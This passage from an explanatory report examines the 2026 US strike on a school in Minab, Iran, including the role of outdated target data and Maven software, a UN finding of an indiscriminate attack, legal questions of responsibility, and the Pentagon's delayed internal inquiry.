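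Bloomberg's sources seem to have been closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's, and they had several more months of findings to draw on. But the officers interviewed in the inquiry may have had their own reasons to mention Maven, since skipping a check looks more excusable if they thought software was doing it. Palantir has a commercial interest in the conclusion that Maven was not at fault. The evidence so far suggests that the main causes were poor upkeep of the database and the decision to bypass the warnings. Too much trust in Maven probably also made people less likely to notice the error in the last days before the strike.

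Software could also give an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence", according to Just Security. An entry in a polished list of recommendations may look as if someone has recently assessed it. No published account shows that this misled anyone at Centcom, but investigators could ask the officers who approved the list what they thought a recommendation meant.

### The UN finding and the US response

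In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent investigators, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding covers the Minab strike and a same-day strike in Lamerd, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. The mission concluded that in Minab the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

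The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. In March, Just Security had been more sceptical that the strike was a war crime. It argued that the strike probably broke the law, but that a mistake caused by old data falls well short of intentionally attacking civilians. It also said commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them that the classification was wrong.

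CNN's report about the bypassed warnings, published four months after that analysis, strengthens the case that commanders knew they were taking a risk. But they could have known the data was old without knowing the building was a school. A prosecutor would want to know exactly what was in the warnings and who read them. Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, because it would not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person had a duty to check or update the data, knew or should have known about that duty, and failed to carry it out.

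The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Other officials have repeated that the United States does not target civilians. That claim doesn't address the mission's finding about Minab, which concerns the failure to verify what the building was.

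In November, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of which cited Minab and accused him of ignoring laws on minimising civilian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* (2026). CBS News' *Why did Hegseth face an impeachment push?* (2026) reports that Hegseth denied wrongdoing and that House Republicans blocked the measure.

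### The unpublished inquiry

After a strike, US analysts normally assess the damage in up to three stages. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two for Minab within a week and that the results indicated US responsibility. In the third, the DIA usually examines all the relevant images and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered that stage, and CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike.

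A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by an officer from outside Centcom, was meant to replace the third stage. One of CNN's sources disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead. The official's argument has some merit, because the DIA would have been reviewing a mistake in its own data. But Centcom also restricted access to what investigators learned from interviewing the people involved, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran may have been unable to learn from the error.

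The investigating officer reportedly submitted an initial report to Centcom in April. The official attributed the delay since then to the need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. According to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*, Representative Adam Smith asked Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, in May why the United States had not taken responsibility. Smith said the military had acknowledged such mistakes quickly in the past, even when it needed more time to work out how to prevent them. In his July letter, Kaine asked who still had to approve the report and what procedures the Pentagon had for analysts who doubted a target.

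In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. Its sources said officials had not made a final decision on timing. Hegseth told a reporter on 20 October that the Pentagon would release the report "when it's time", according to Rupar (2026).

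On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru wrote that the Pentagon had still not explained what caused the strike. There was no sign of the report by early December.

Congress may try to force the report's release. A draft defence bill in the House would give the Pentagon 30 days to send it to the armed services committee, but the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon declared the report finished. The Senate's draft has similar aims. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said publicly in October that it was still going on.
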